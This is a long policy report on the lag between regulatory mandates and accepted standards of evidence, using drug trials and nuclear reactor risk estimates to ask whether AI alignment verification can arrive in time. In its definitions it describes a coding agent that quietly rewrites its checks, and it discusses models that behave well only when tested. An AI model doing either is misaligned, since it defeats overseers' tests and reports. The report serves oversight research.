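# How long accepted standards of evidence take to follow a regulatory mandate, and whether AI timelines leave enough time

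## What is being measured: a mandate, a standard of evidence and the years between them

Governments often forbid companies to sell dangerous products, such as drugs, reactors and aircraft, until they have shown that the products are safe or that they work. These rules have little effect until regulators and companies agree on what evidence is sufficient. Legislatures have repeatedly passed the rule before any such agreement existed and left others to work it out. That has taken between almost no time and several decades, depending on the product and on how the time is measured.

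Lawmakers and AI companies are now discussing similar rules for artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told US senators in a statement that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a law under which outside testers would examine the most capable models for four risks, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further that September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need that body's approval before public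 deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar let the new body decide what evidence approval would require.

That decision may be the hard part. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined each provision of another plan, from the AI company OpenAI. Two of the plan's four central risks, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development, have no accepted measurement. Khan concluded that a duty to monitor something the field cannot yet define binds nobody until someone can measure it. A government could therefore require proof that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what people intend, before anyone knows how to supply the proof. Some supporters of such laws hope that the requirement itself would lead to the necessary science. Estimates of how long this would take are loose.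 Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief, allowed "months, if not years" for setting up a licensing agency and its standards, and Khan expects the work to take multiple years. For earlier mandates, the years between the mandate and an accepted standard of evidence can be counted.

### The terms

A *mandate* is a binding rule that requires a maker to show that a product has some property, such as safety, before or while selling it. One example is the 1962 US law that required drug companies to show that their drugs worked. Many mandates are what Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires experiments and grants or refuses a licence based partly or wholly on the results. The term excludes voluntary schemes.

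An *evidentiary standard* is the agreed account of which tests, analyses or records count as showing the property, and how much of them is enough. Under the standard for drugs, companies know to run trials against a comparison group and reviewers know how to read the results. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists the conditions such a standard requires. Regulators must be able to define the product, so that results from one sample apply to the next. They must know which harms to look for and be able to assign them probabilities. They must be able to confirm that the experiments took place, and they need common rules for turning raw results into quantities they can use to make a decision. Drugs mostly meet these conditions. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have studied that risk so thoroughly that reviewers know where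 to look and have statistics to judge it by. Advanced AI meets the conditions less well, because a developer may be able to alter a model easily after the tests, and because some of the harms in question have never occurred. Carpenter does not conclude that such a standard is impossible for AI, since the conditions could be met later.

A mandate can exist without a standard. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires annual audits of large AI developers and tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a different bill, quotes both that wording and a letter in which industry associations call today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". California has since begun looking for standards without a mandate to follow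 them. Its new law, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, sets up working groups to help identify safety standards within a voluntary framework.

*Verification science* is the body of methods for establishing whether a system has a claimed property. In medicine, it includes the randomized trial and the statistics for interpreting it. Methods can exist for years before a regulator adopts them, and a regulator can also write down a procedure that measures very little.

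For AI, the main property at issue is *alignment*, meaning that the system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is testing it. An aligned coding agent told to make a program pass its checks fixes the program rather than quietly rewriting the checks, whether or not it sees signs that someone is watching. Alignment is difficult to establish mainly because tests record only behavior during testing, while the claim also covers behavior everywhere else.

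*Transformative AI* means AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Systems that could do most scientific and engineering work without people would qualify.

Developers may present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. For example, the operator of a chemical plant might list everything that could go wrong and explain why the plant would contain each failure.

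Regulators who lack a standard usually accept an *interim rule* in place of the missing evidence rather than stop all sales. The rule might be a minimum distance between a reactor and the nearest town, or the opinion of a panel of experts. Official discretion can fill the same gap, as it did for AI in the United States in the summer of 2026. An executive order of June 2, quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Fable returned some weeks later with new guardrails. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing, objected that nobody knew what had made the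 models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. That objection is fair whether or not one supports licensing, because there was no public standard of evidence for the decision.

### Where the count starts and stops

The *lag* is the number of years between a mandate and an evidentiary standard. Khan gives a small example from computer security. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report, so the lag was at least four years and growing. Completed cases are harder to measure, because a standard does not become accepted on a single day.

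The *first written standard* is the earliest official or consensus document that sets out what evidence the regulator requires. It is the easiest of the three to date but the least meaningful, because companies may contest it and reviewers may ignore it. An *accepted standard* is a written standard that the regulator applies routinely, industry follows, and courts or expert reviewers uphold. A court ruling, where there is one, clearly marks its date; otherwise the historian has to judge when practice became routine. A *field-checked standard* is an accepted standard that someone has checked against real use and corrected where it was misleading. Car emissions regulators had a test from the start but took decades to bring it into line with real driving, so the lag is either close to zero or decades long, depending on which standard we date.

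The starting date is also a choice. It is usually the date of the law, but sometimes the law is old and general, and regulators apply it without much trouble until their usual methods fail on a new technology. Authorities required aircraft to be safe long before manufacturers gave computers control of flight. The requirement didn't change, but the usual practice of estimating how often a part will fail did not work for software. Counting from the first air safety law would add decades in which nobody was looking for a software standard, so in such cases it is better to count from when the technology made the law hard to apply.

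AI could fit either description. A statute on alignment would set its own starting date. But AI companies are already subject to existing law, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out. A court might interpret that law as imposing a general duty of safety that nobody knows how to apply to an advanced model.

People also confuse the lag with the time it takes to invent a safer technology, or to get one product approved. The three-point seat belt is a technology that meets a requirement. A crash test shows whether the belts in a given design work, and once the test exists, putting next year's car through it only takes scheduling. *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, says that AI has no three-point seat belt yet, which is a criticism of the technology. It also reports that scores on safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capability,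 which is a problem with the tests, because a more capable model can appear safer when it isn't. A better training method might make models safer without anyone being able to tell from the scores that it had worked. For the same reason, a developer could already have an aligned model and be unable to demonstrate it.

The time a drug takes to get approved differs from the time regulators take to define the evidence they require. Amodei gives seven to eight years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the regulatory pipeline. That is how long one drug takes to be tested against an existing standard, and it doesn't depend on how long the standard took to write. Its similarity to the eight years between the 1962 drug law and the 1970 definition of a well-controlled trial is a coincidence.

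### The comparison with AI

Whether a standard for alignment would arrive in time comes down to an inequality:

mandate date + lag − head start < date by which regulators need the evidence

As a hypothetical example, a mandate passed in 2028, with a ten-year lag and a four-year head start, would produce a standard in 2034. That would be soon enough if the systems that require it appear in 2036, but three years late if they appear in 2031.

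Legislatures set the date of a mandate. The EU's AI Act has already set one for the properties it covers. In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and no one can give a firm year for a federal mandate.

The lag has to be estimated from the records of drugs, reactors, aircraft software and car emissions, and each record gives a range because the start and end can be defined in different ways. The accepted standard is the natural end point here, since a document constrains nobody until regulators apply it. For someone who thinks a misleading test of alignment would be worse than none, the field-checked standard is the better end point, and the expected wait is longer.

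The head start is the easiest term to misjudge. It should include only the lead that AI verification has over the older field at the same stage, because a historical lag already reflects what the older field knew when its own mandate arrived. Subtracting all the years researchers have already spent on AI verification would therefore overstate the head start. According to Carpenter, medicine and pharmacology took a century or more to reach the point where the risks of most drugs are well known and carry probabilities, and part of that century came before 1962. If AI verification is behind where the older field was, the head start is negative and the wait is longer. Two informed descriptions of the field's present state differ in tone, though both can be right, and neither can be converted into years. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* rates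 the evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models, as much better than nothing. A supporter of independent verification bodies, writing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, concedes that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

This report takes the deadline for a standard of evidence from forecasts of transformative AI, corrected for use inside companies. A developer can use a system internally before selling it, so regulators may need the evidence well before any public launch.

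The terms also affect one another. A pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose would delay the date of need until rules existed, at least in countries that observed the pause. Those who expect a mandate to create its own science are claiming that the legal requirement shortens the lag.

Some argue that once a company cannot sell without proof, it will pay for proof, and skilled people and data will follow the money. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies under government oversight, which would attract investment in new regulatory methods. The AI Now Institute finds a precedent in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, whose control over market entry led firms to research how their drugs work and organized a field of expertise. Carpenter gives a mechanism: the regulator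 probably sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, so the company has reason to run more experiments. The Center for AI Policy thinks even a modest requirement might help, because compulsory analyses and reports would build the evidence for later rules. The main doubt is that demand cannot produce a method nobody can find. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) observes that a regulatory goal may be unachievable for now because the necessary technology does not exist, and cites proposals to watermark AI output, which experts doubt anyone can do reliably for text. The AI Now Institute also warns that under FDA-style rules for base models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build products, identifying all the possible harms in advance may prove intractable. And if no available test can distinguish an aligned model from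 one that behaves well only when tested, more spending on testing will produce more results without showing whether the model is aligned.

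## Drugs: from the 1962 effectiveness law to the 1970 definition of a well-controlled trial

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe, and since 1962, evidence that it works. The 1938 law did not specify the method of proof. The 1962 law required it to be "adequate" and "well-controlled", but Congress did not define those terms, and the FDA published a lasting definition only in 1970. The AI Now Institute's claim that control over market entry organized a field of expertise is based on this history, so it matters how much of that expertise existed before the law.

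### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poison related to antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The FDA could act against it only because it was sold as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none, according to the agency historian Junod in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

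Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that a new drug was safe. The Act named no methods and gave companies little reason to look for better ones. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not responded within sixty days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days. FDA reviewers could ask for more data, and they kept worthless cancer and diabetes remedies off the market by classing them as unsafe, but they did not regulate how companies ran trials until 1961. In 1944 FDA scientists published an outline of good trial design in the American Medical Association's journal, with a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation".

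Companies mostly submitted testimony. William Goodrich, then the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company physician would leave samples with a local doctor and get back a letter saying, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Robert Temple joined the FDA in 1972 and later directed its Office of Medical Policy. He told Bren, who wrote a history of controlled trials for the agency, that early safety reviews had "no standards, no controlled trials, and no post-marketing surveillance". He added that the safety wording of 1938 had not changed since, though the FDA had learned a great deal about how to interpret it.

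In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices. Drug companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, so the senators examined that research. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The resulting bill passed only after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies across 46 countries. Although the thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, the main new requirement in the 1962 amendments was proof of effectiveness.

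The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect its label claimed. This evidence had to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. In American law, "substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard, below a preponderance of the evidence. The Senate committee chose it so that a drug could meet the standard even when responsible experts disagreed about it. The requirement for adequate and well-controlled investigations was more demanding, and it came out of a last-minute compromise. Junod reports that the industry did not appreciate its significance, but a government lawyer saw immediately that it "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

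The amendments also required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Before 1962, they could sell it unless the agency objected. Drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone would also have to meet the new effectiveness requirement, after a two-year grace period.

### What researchers could already do

Witnesses at the hearings had told the senators that a well-controlled study involved a control group, random allocation of patients and precautions against bias. The patients in a control group resemble those receiving the new drug but get something else, or nothing, so the drug is the most likely explanation for any difference in outcomes.

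Chalmers (2011), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*, traces the idea of creating comparable treatment groups back through several centuries of medicine. In a test reported in 1854, the physician Thomas Graham Balfour studied whether belladonna prevented scarlet fever by splitting 151 boys into two groups, taking them alternately from a list "to avoid the imputation of selection". Alternation became common in the first half of the twentieth century, but a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the drug could choose which patient to enroll next. In 1933, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill saw signs that a British pneumonia study had not followed strict alternation, because its two groups were unequal in size.

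Hill applied his remedy in a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs, which the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public body, began in 1947. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) reprints the procedure. Hill used random numbers to draw up a sequence of assignments for each sex at each hospital. The assignments went into sealed envelopes marked only with the hospital's name and a number. A panel decided whether a patient was eligible without knowing what the next envelope contained. The central office opened the envelope only after the panel had accepted the patient, and the card inside assigned the patient to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone, the usual treatment. The control patients did not know that they were in a study, and the specialists who read the chest X-rays did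 not know who had received the drug. After six months, 7% of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 27% of the 52 controls, according to The Clinical Times' *MRC Streptomycin Trial for Pulmonary Tuberculosis*.

Britain did not have enough of the drug to treat everyone, so leaving some patients untreated was easier to defend. Patients and doctors were pressing the government for supplies, and under Hill's scheme the MRC's staff could reply that they did not decide who got the drug. Yoshioka thinks this protection from outside pressure mattered as much to the scheme's adoption as Hill's concern for comparable groups did.

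The trial had weaknesses as a model for later ones. Philip D'Arcy Hart, who helped design it, pointed out in *A change in scientific approach* (1999) that it used no placebo and that both doctors and patients knew who was getting injections. An MRC trial of a cold remedy in 1943–44 had been better in both respects, but it had allocated patients by rotation. Researchers were also slow to adopt random allocation. Chalmers finds that alternation remained the usual way to form unbiased groups until well after the war, and Junod cites an expert's estimate from 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group at all. When Congress passed the 1962 amendments, a good method had been available for fourteen years, but many researchers still did not use it.

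### From the amendments to a written definition

For several years after 1962, companies were, in Junod's phrase, more or less "on their own". The FDA issued rules in 1963 on when a company could begin testing a drug in people and on the phases of testing, but a company usually learned what counted as proof of effectiveness from a letter explaining why its application had failed. The agency kept its distance partly on purpose, because officials feared that staff who helped plan a trial could not judge its results neutrally. In the meantime, reviewers decided case by case whether a new drug had been shown to be effective.

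The FDA had to be more explicit about its standard of evidence when it turned to old drugs. About 4,000 formulations that it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 were still on sale, and it did not have the staff to review them. On 17 June 1966 it contracted with the National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council for what became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. According to the federal judge Latchum (1970), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, thirty panels, each with six experts in one field of drug therapy, spent about two years on the products of 237 firms. The study again relied on expert opinion, though it was better organized, and the panels drew on company data, the FDA's files, published studies and their own professional knowledge.

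The panels rated about 7% of the drugs ineffective, or ineffective as fixed combinations of ingredients. Most got intermediate ratings, such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective". The results look worse when counted by claim. In a 1973 opinion reprinted by FindLaw, the Supreme Court reported that 70% of the roughly 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs were effective for every use on their labels.

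A panel's rating did not remove a drug from sale. One of the first products the FDA tried to withdraw was Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. In 1969 a federal court in Michigan blocked the withdrawal, and a court in Delaware did the same for an American Home Products product. Both courts were concerned that the FDA was making companies prove that their studies were "adequate and well-controlled" just to get a hearing on that question. The agency had also never published a definition of the phrase.

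The FDA now faced a possible formal hearing for each drug it wanted to withdraw. Herbert Ley, who led its Bureau of Medicine and then the whole agency, backed publishing a definition of a well-controlled trial and refusing a hearing to any company whose studies plainly failed to meet it. The FDA published the first version on 19 September 1969, and it took effect at once. In the same issue of the *Federal Register*, the FDA ordered Panalba and six related products off the market. Upjohn appealed, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed the order on 3 March 1970 in *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (Phillips, 1970).

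By then the Delaware court had struck down the September rules because the FDA had issued them without notice or a chance to comment. The court did not rule on their scientific content. The FDA proposed similar rules on 17 February 1970, received comments from two trade associations, fifteen drug firms and one professor of pharmacology, and issued the final version on 8 May 1970.

The injunctions and the first definition both date from 1969, so the agency produced a definition quickly once it badly needed one. This suggests that the process took eight years because the agency had earlier lacked a pressing reason to write a definition, and perhaps the staff, rather than because the science was slow.

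### What the 1970 rule required

Under the rule, a study had to have a clear objective. Its investigators had to choose suitable patients, assign them to groups in a way that minimized bias and make sure that the groups were comparable in such things as age and severity of disease. They had to explain how they observed and recorded results and what they had done to limit bias. They had to summarize their analysis, including any appropriate statistics. And they had to compare the drug with one of four kinds of control:

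| Control | What the investigator compares | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Treated patients with similar untreated patients | Outcomes are objective and the placebo effect is negligible |
| Placebo | The drug with an inactive look-alike | Withholding treatment does not harm patients |
| Active treatment | The drug with a therapy already known to work | Leaving patients untreated would be against their interest |
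| Historical | Treated patients with well-documented past cases | The course of the disease is predictable, as in acute childhood leukemia at the time |

The rule did not require random assignment, and the FDA could waive any of the criteria for a particular study, so the standard was looser than the randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that later became the benchmark. But uncontrolled studies could not establish effectiveness on their own, though they could support other evidence, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports or "random experience".

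Junod writes that the September 1969 rules also required a company to submit positive results from at least two clinical studies to avoid losing approval without a hearing. The definition of a well-controlled trial, which the Supreme Court printed as an appendix in 1973, does not specify a number of studies.

The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association challenged the final rules in court, arguing that Congress had meant to let a company sell any drug that a substantial number of experts believed to be effective. Judge Latchum rejected this argument on 20 October 1970. He wrote that the legislative history showed Congress wanted controlled investigations rather than belief, and that the FDA's criteria were "minimal requirements for any valid objective study". The association had conceded much of the scientific argument in its comments to the FDA, where it wrote that there was "very little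 dispute" about such principles as guidelines for present and future trials. It objected mainly to applying them to drugs already on sale, for which it wanted a lower standard or more time, and it warned that there were too few investigators to retest all those drugs.

The question reached the Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), one of several related cases decided together. Hynson sold Lutrexin for premature labor and other conditions. It first supported the drug with a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later sent more data. The Court upheld the FDA's power to refuse a hearing when a company had no evidence that met the rule on its face. It called doctors' impressions "treacherous", "no matter how fervently held". The Court still gave Hynson a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought the company had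 submitted enough to deserve one.

Some of the definition's criteria were easy to check on paper, such as whether a study included a summary of its analysis. Others required judgment, and according to the opinion, the FDA might not be entitled to deny a hearing based on those. One was whether the method of choosing patients gave "adequate assurance" that they were suitable, which reused "adequate," a word that Congress had left undefined and that the definition was meant to explain.

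### How practice changed after 1970

The review of old drugs removed more than 1,000 products from the market, by Junod's count. Nightingale (1981), in *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, described the review as "almost completed" nineteen years after the law that required it. In the meantime, companies kept selling many drugs that had never met the new test of effectiveness.

New applications were also slow to improve. Temple remembered that even in the early 1970s the trials companies submitted often had no protocol, the written plan that fixes what investigators will do, and almost never had a statistical plan. Gasch (1975) describes one example in the judgment in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*. Edison wanted to sell a mixture of thyroid extract and vitamin B12. The FDA dismissed three of its five studies as anecdotal and found that the other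 two had no control group. In 1973 more than 200 supporters of the drug sent in testimonial letters. The court still ordered a hearing, because the FDA had never properly answered Edison's argument that the comparison the agency wanted might endanger patients. The FDA was applying its standard routinely by then. Gasch noted that it had not granted a single hearing on a drug application between May 1970 and April 1973, which made its good faith harder to assume.

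Companies also needed more detail than a general definition could give, because a trial of an antidepressant has to measure different things from a trial of an ulcer drug. Sponsors complained about the lack of guidance, and the FDA worked with outside committees to write guidelines for particular classes of drugs. Nightingale counted 23 guidelines in print by 1981. Junod puts the total at nearly thirty and dates the work to the late 1970s.

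Meanwhile, reviewers were finding that controlled trials could still mislead. In an early painkiller trial, the investigators found no overall effect, so they divided the patients by severity and reported a benefit for those with moderate or severe pain. Their next trial showed a benefit only for patients with mild pain. Cases like this led the FDA to require investigators to state in advance how they would judge success. A 1980 trial of Anturane, a drug meant to prevent sudden death after a heart attack, was randomized, double-blind and placebo-controlled, with about 1,600 participants. But the published results left out nine people who had died, eight of whom had been taking the drug. Temple told Bren that the apparent benefit disappeared once reviewers counted the excluded patients. The FDA now requires companies to account for everyone who enters a trial.

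The correction to dosing methods came closest to a field check. Until the late 1970s, investigators usually raised each patient's dose step by step. Patients who responded poorly ended up on the highest doses, which made high doses look less effective than they were, and investigators learned little about low ones. As a result, some drugs reached the market at doses the FDA later recognized as excessive. In the early 1980s the agency began urging companies to randomly assign patients to fixed doses, and in 1985 it added this design to its regulation.

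The FDA has also relaxed the standard where people would die waiting for full proof. It sometimes accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function or whether they survive. Blood pressure is one, because lowering it reduces strokes. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, before there was specific evidence that it prevented heart disease. AIDS made the need for such substitutes more urgent. The FDA had approved the first HIV drug, AZT, because it sharply reduced deaths, but some patients did not respond to it or could not tolerate it. The agency approved a second drug, didanosine, because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and there was good evidence that a higher count predicted better health.

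In 1992 the agency turned this practice into a rule, known as accelerated approval, for serious and life-threatening illnesses. A company may sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, if the drug seems to offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must then complete controlled trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trials fail. The rule let companies supply part of the proof after sales began, but still required it. It also relied on earlier research, because no one can say what a measurement is likely to predict until someone has studied how it relates to the outcome.

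### The length of the lag

The lag depends heavily on the choice of dates:

| End point | From the 1962 amendments | From the 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting written definition, May 1970 | 8 years | 32 years |
| Supreme Court approval, June 1973 | 11 years | 35 years |
| Correction of misleading dose trials, 1985 | 23 years | 47 years |

The 1970 definition was the first written standard to survive, but 1973 is a better date for when the standard became accepted. By then the FDA was applying it routinely, and that year the Supreme Court upheld it. Someone who gives more weight to industry practice could reasonably choose the late 1970s, when the guidelines for drug classes appeared.

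There is a good case for measuring the delay from 1962. Congress that year wrote the words that the 1970 rule defined, and for most drugs no earlier law had required companies to show effectiveness. But 1938 was when companies first had to prove anything before selling a new drug, and the 1938 law's "adequate tests" was as undefined as "well-controlled". According to Temple, the evidence for safety didn't improve much until companies also had to show effectiveness. It is therefore fairer to start from 1938 for a law that only requires a product to be safe, and from 1962 for a law that at least indicates what kind of evidence is needed.

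### Whether the law created the method

FDA officials give the law much credit. Temple told Bren that in 1962 most people did not know how to run a controlled trial, and that the requirement for adequate and well-controlled studies "changed all of medical science". Robert O'Neill, who directed the agency's biostatistics office, called it the major force behind good principles for such trials. Both men spent decades at the FDA and may be biased in its favor, but the record supports part of what they say. Reviewers saw far more trials than any single researcher could, including failures that companies would not have published, and this experience led them to correct how trials handled excluded patients and doses.

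The central idea, however, came from Britain, where the MRC ran its streptomycin trial fourteen years before the amendments. Hart credited that trial with leading, "after some years", to the nearly universal use of random allocation, though as one of its designers he was no more neutral than the FDA's officials. Junod acknowledges that in the early 1960s the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about running good trials than the FDA did. The FDA itself wrote in the 1970 rule that the principles it was setting out had developed "over a period of years" and that scientists already recognized them.

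The period from 1938 to 1962 also gives some reason to doubt that a mandate creates its own science. For 24 years companies had to submit adequate tests of safety, yet no accepted account of an adequate test emerged. This period is hard to compare with the one after 1962, because the 1938 Act let drugs through by default and so gave companies little reason to invest in better evidence. The 1962 amendments changed the default and specified controlled investigations, and by then the method was available. We cannot tell from the history how much each of these factors contributed.

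Most plausibly, the law spread an existing method to companies that had been slow to adopt it, and the FDA then improved the method by enforcing its use. The eight years between the law and the written definition went mostly to administration and litigation. The controlled trial had already been invented by then, and the step from Balfour's alternating list to Hill's sealed envelopes alone had taken 94 years. Eight years would be a fair estimate for AI only if researchers already had a test of alignment as useful as the controlled trial was in 1962.

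## Nuclear reactors: four decades from licensing to accepted estimates of accident risk

Congress required controlled drug trials fourteen years after researchers had shown how to run one, but it regulated nuclear power before anyone could estimate the probability of a serious accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required civilian reactors to be safe, and the regulator licensed them for two decades without such an estimate. Engineers produced the first full estimate in 1975. The regulator partly withdrew its support for it four years later and did not adopt a general policy of using the method until 1995.

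### What the Act required

In *Public Law 703* (1954), the U.S. Congress ended the federal government's monopoly on owning reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging a private industry and protecting the public from it. Congress left the AEC to decide what information it needed from an applicant to find that a reactor would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not specify a test for adequate protection or a tolerable level of risk.

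The first contested license reached the Supreme Court. In 1956 a company applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about the design, but the AEC issued a construction permit anyway, and three labor unions challenged it. The Court ruled in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) that the AEC could allow construction if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could eventually run a reactor of that general type there without undue risk. The AEC had to make a definite finding of safety only before the reactor started up. Companies could therefore begin building while the evidence was incomplete, and the AEC could decide in its regulations what further evidence to require.

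### Distance, containment and a list of accidents

Regulators at first had little evidence to ask for. In an early paper, *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller pointed out that there had been essentially no serious reactor accidents, and so no statistics of the kind insurance companies use. Deciding what risk was acceptable therefore took judgment. They attributed the clean record partly to luck and wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day.

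The AEC's first interim rule was distance. In 1947 it had set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, to review its own reactors. The committee proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The formula set the exclusion distance in miles at one hundredth of the square root of a reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium site in Washington State, therefore needed 5 miles. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the regulator, quotes the committee as saying that "in our present state of knowledge" it could not recommend letting people live any closer. Even at Hanford, some of the exclusion zones crossed the site's boundary. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would have needed about 17 miles, but power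 companies wanted to build near their customers.

Containment buildings made it acceptable to put reactors closer to populated areas. Under the siting criteria that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1962, applicants had to assume that much of the core had melted and released radioactive material into the building, but that the building leaked only at its design rate. They then calculated the dose to someone outside, which could not exceed 25 rem to the whole body. This limit matched the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers.

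The AEC also had applicants analyze a list of *design-basis accidents*, which the plant had to withstand. Engineers chose events they considered credible, such as the rupture of a main cooling pipe or the loss of outside electricity. They left out a meteor strike, which they considered possible but not credible. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains that, for each accident, the applicant used a deliberately pessimistic model to calculate quantities such as the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel and the peak pressure in the containment building. The results had to stay within limits set by the regulator. This procedure analyzed the consequences of an accident rigorously but relied on judgment for its likelihood. A plant could also pass every calculation and still be vulnerable to a combination of failures that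 was not on the list.

### Failed estimates, 1953 to 1965

Officials wanted accident probabilities from the start. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1950 the Safeguards Committee said its worries about Hanford would disappear if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric (GE), which ran the site, had been unable to supply the "foolproof" safety devices that the committee wanted. In a 1953 memorandum, GE's director of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the estimates.

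GE's attempt rested on the same idea as the later, successful method, but within eight months GE realized that it could not produce realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and their failure records were in a form that the statisticians could not easily use. Bartel adds that the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. GE went on studying how often individual components failed, but in 1964 its staff admitted that, despite considerable effort, they had not managed to model the whole reactor.

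Meanwhile, Congress was considering a limit on the industry's liability for accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which examined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. In the worst case, in which the cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed, it estimated that an accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. To estimate the probability, the AEC polled experts. Some refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that anyone could calculate one. The AEC settled on a range around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

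Congress asked for an update in 1964, expecting newer safety systems to reduce the estimated consequences of an accident. But reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material, so the estimates were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to put these figures in context by estimating the probability of such an accident. The company's first estimate used the short operating record and showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. The second combined judgment, component data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year for each reactor. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless,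 and the AEC did not publish the update.

The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. A few accident-free years can only set an upper limit on the accident rate, and this limit was too high to reassure anyone. The second method could produce a much lower number because it multiplied many small probabilities. This multiplication is legitimate only if the analyst has thought of every important path to an accident and the failures along each path are independent.

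### A small fault tree

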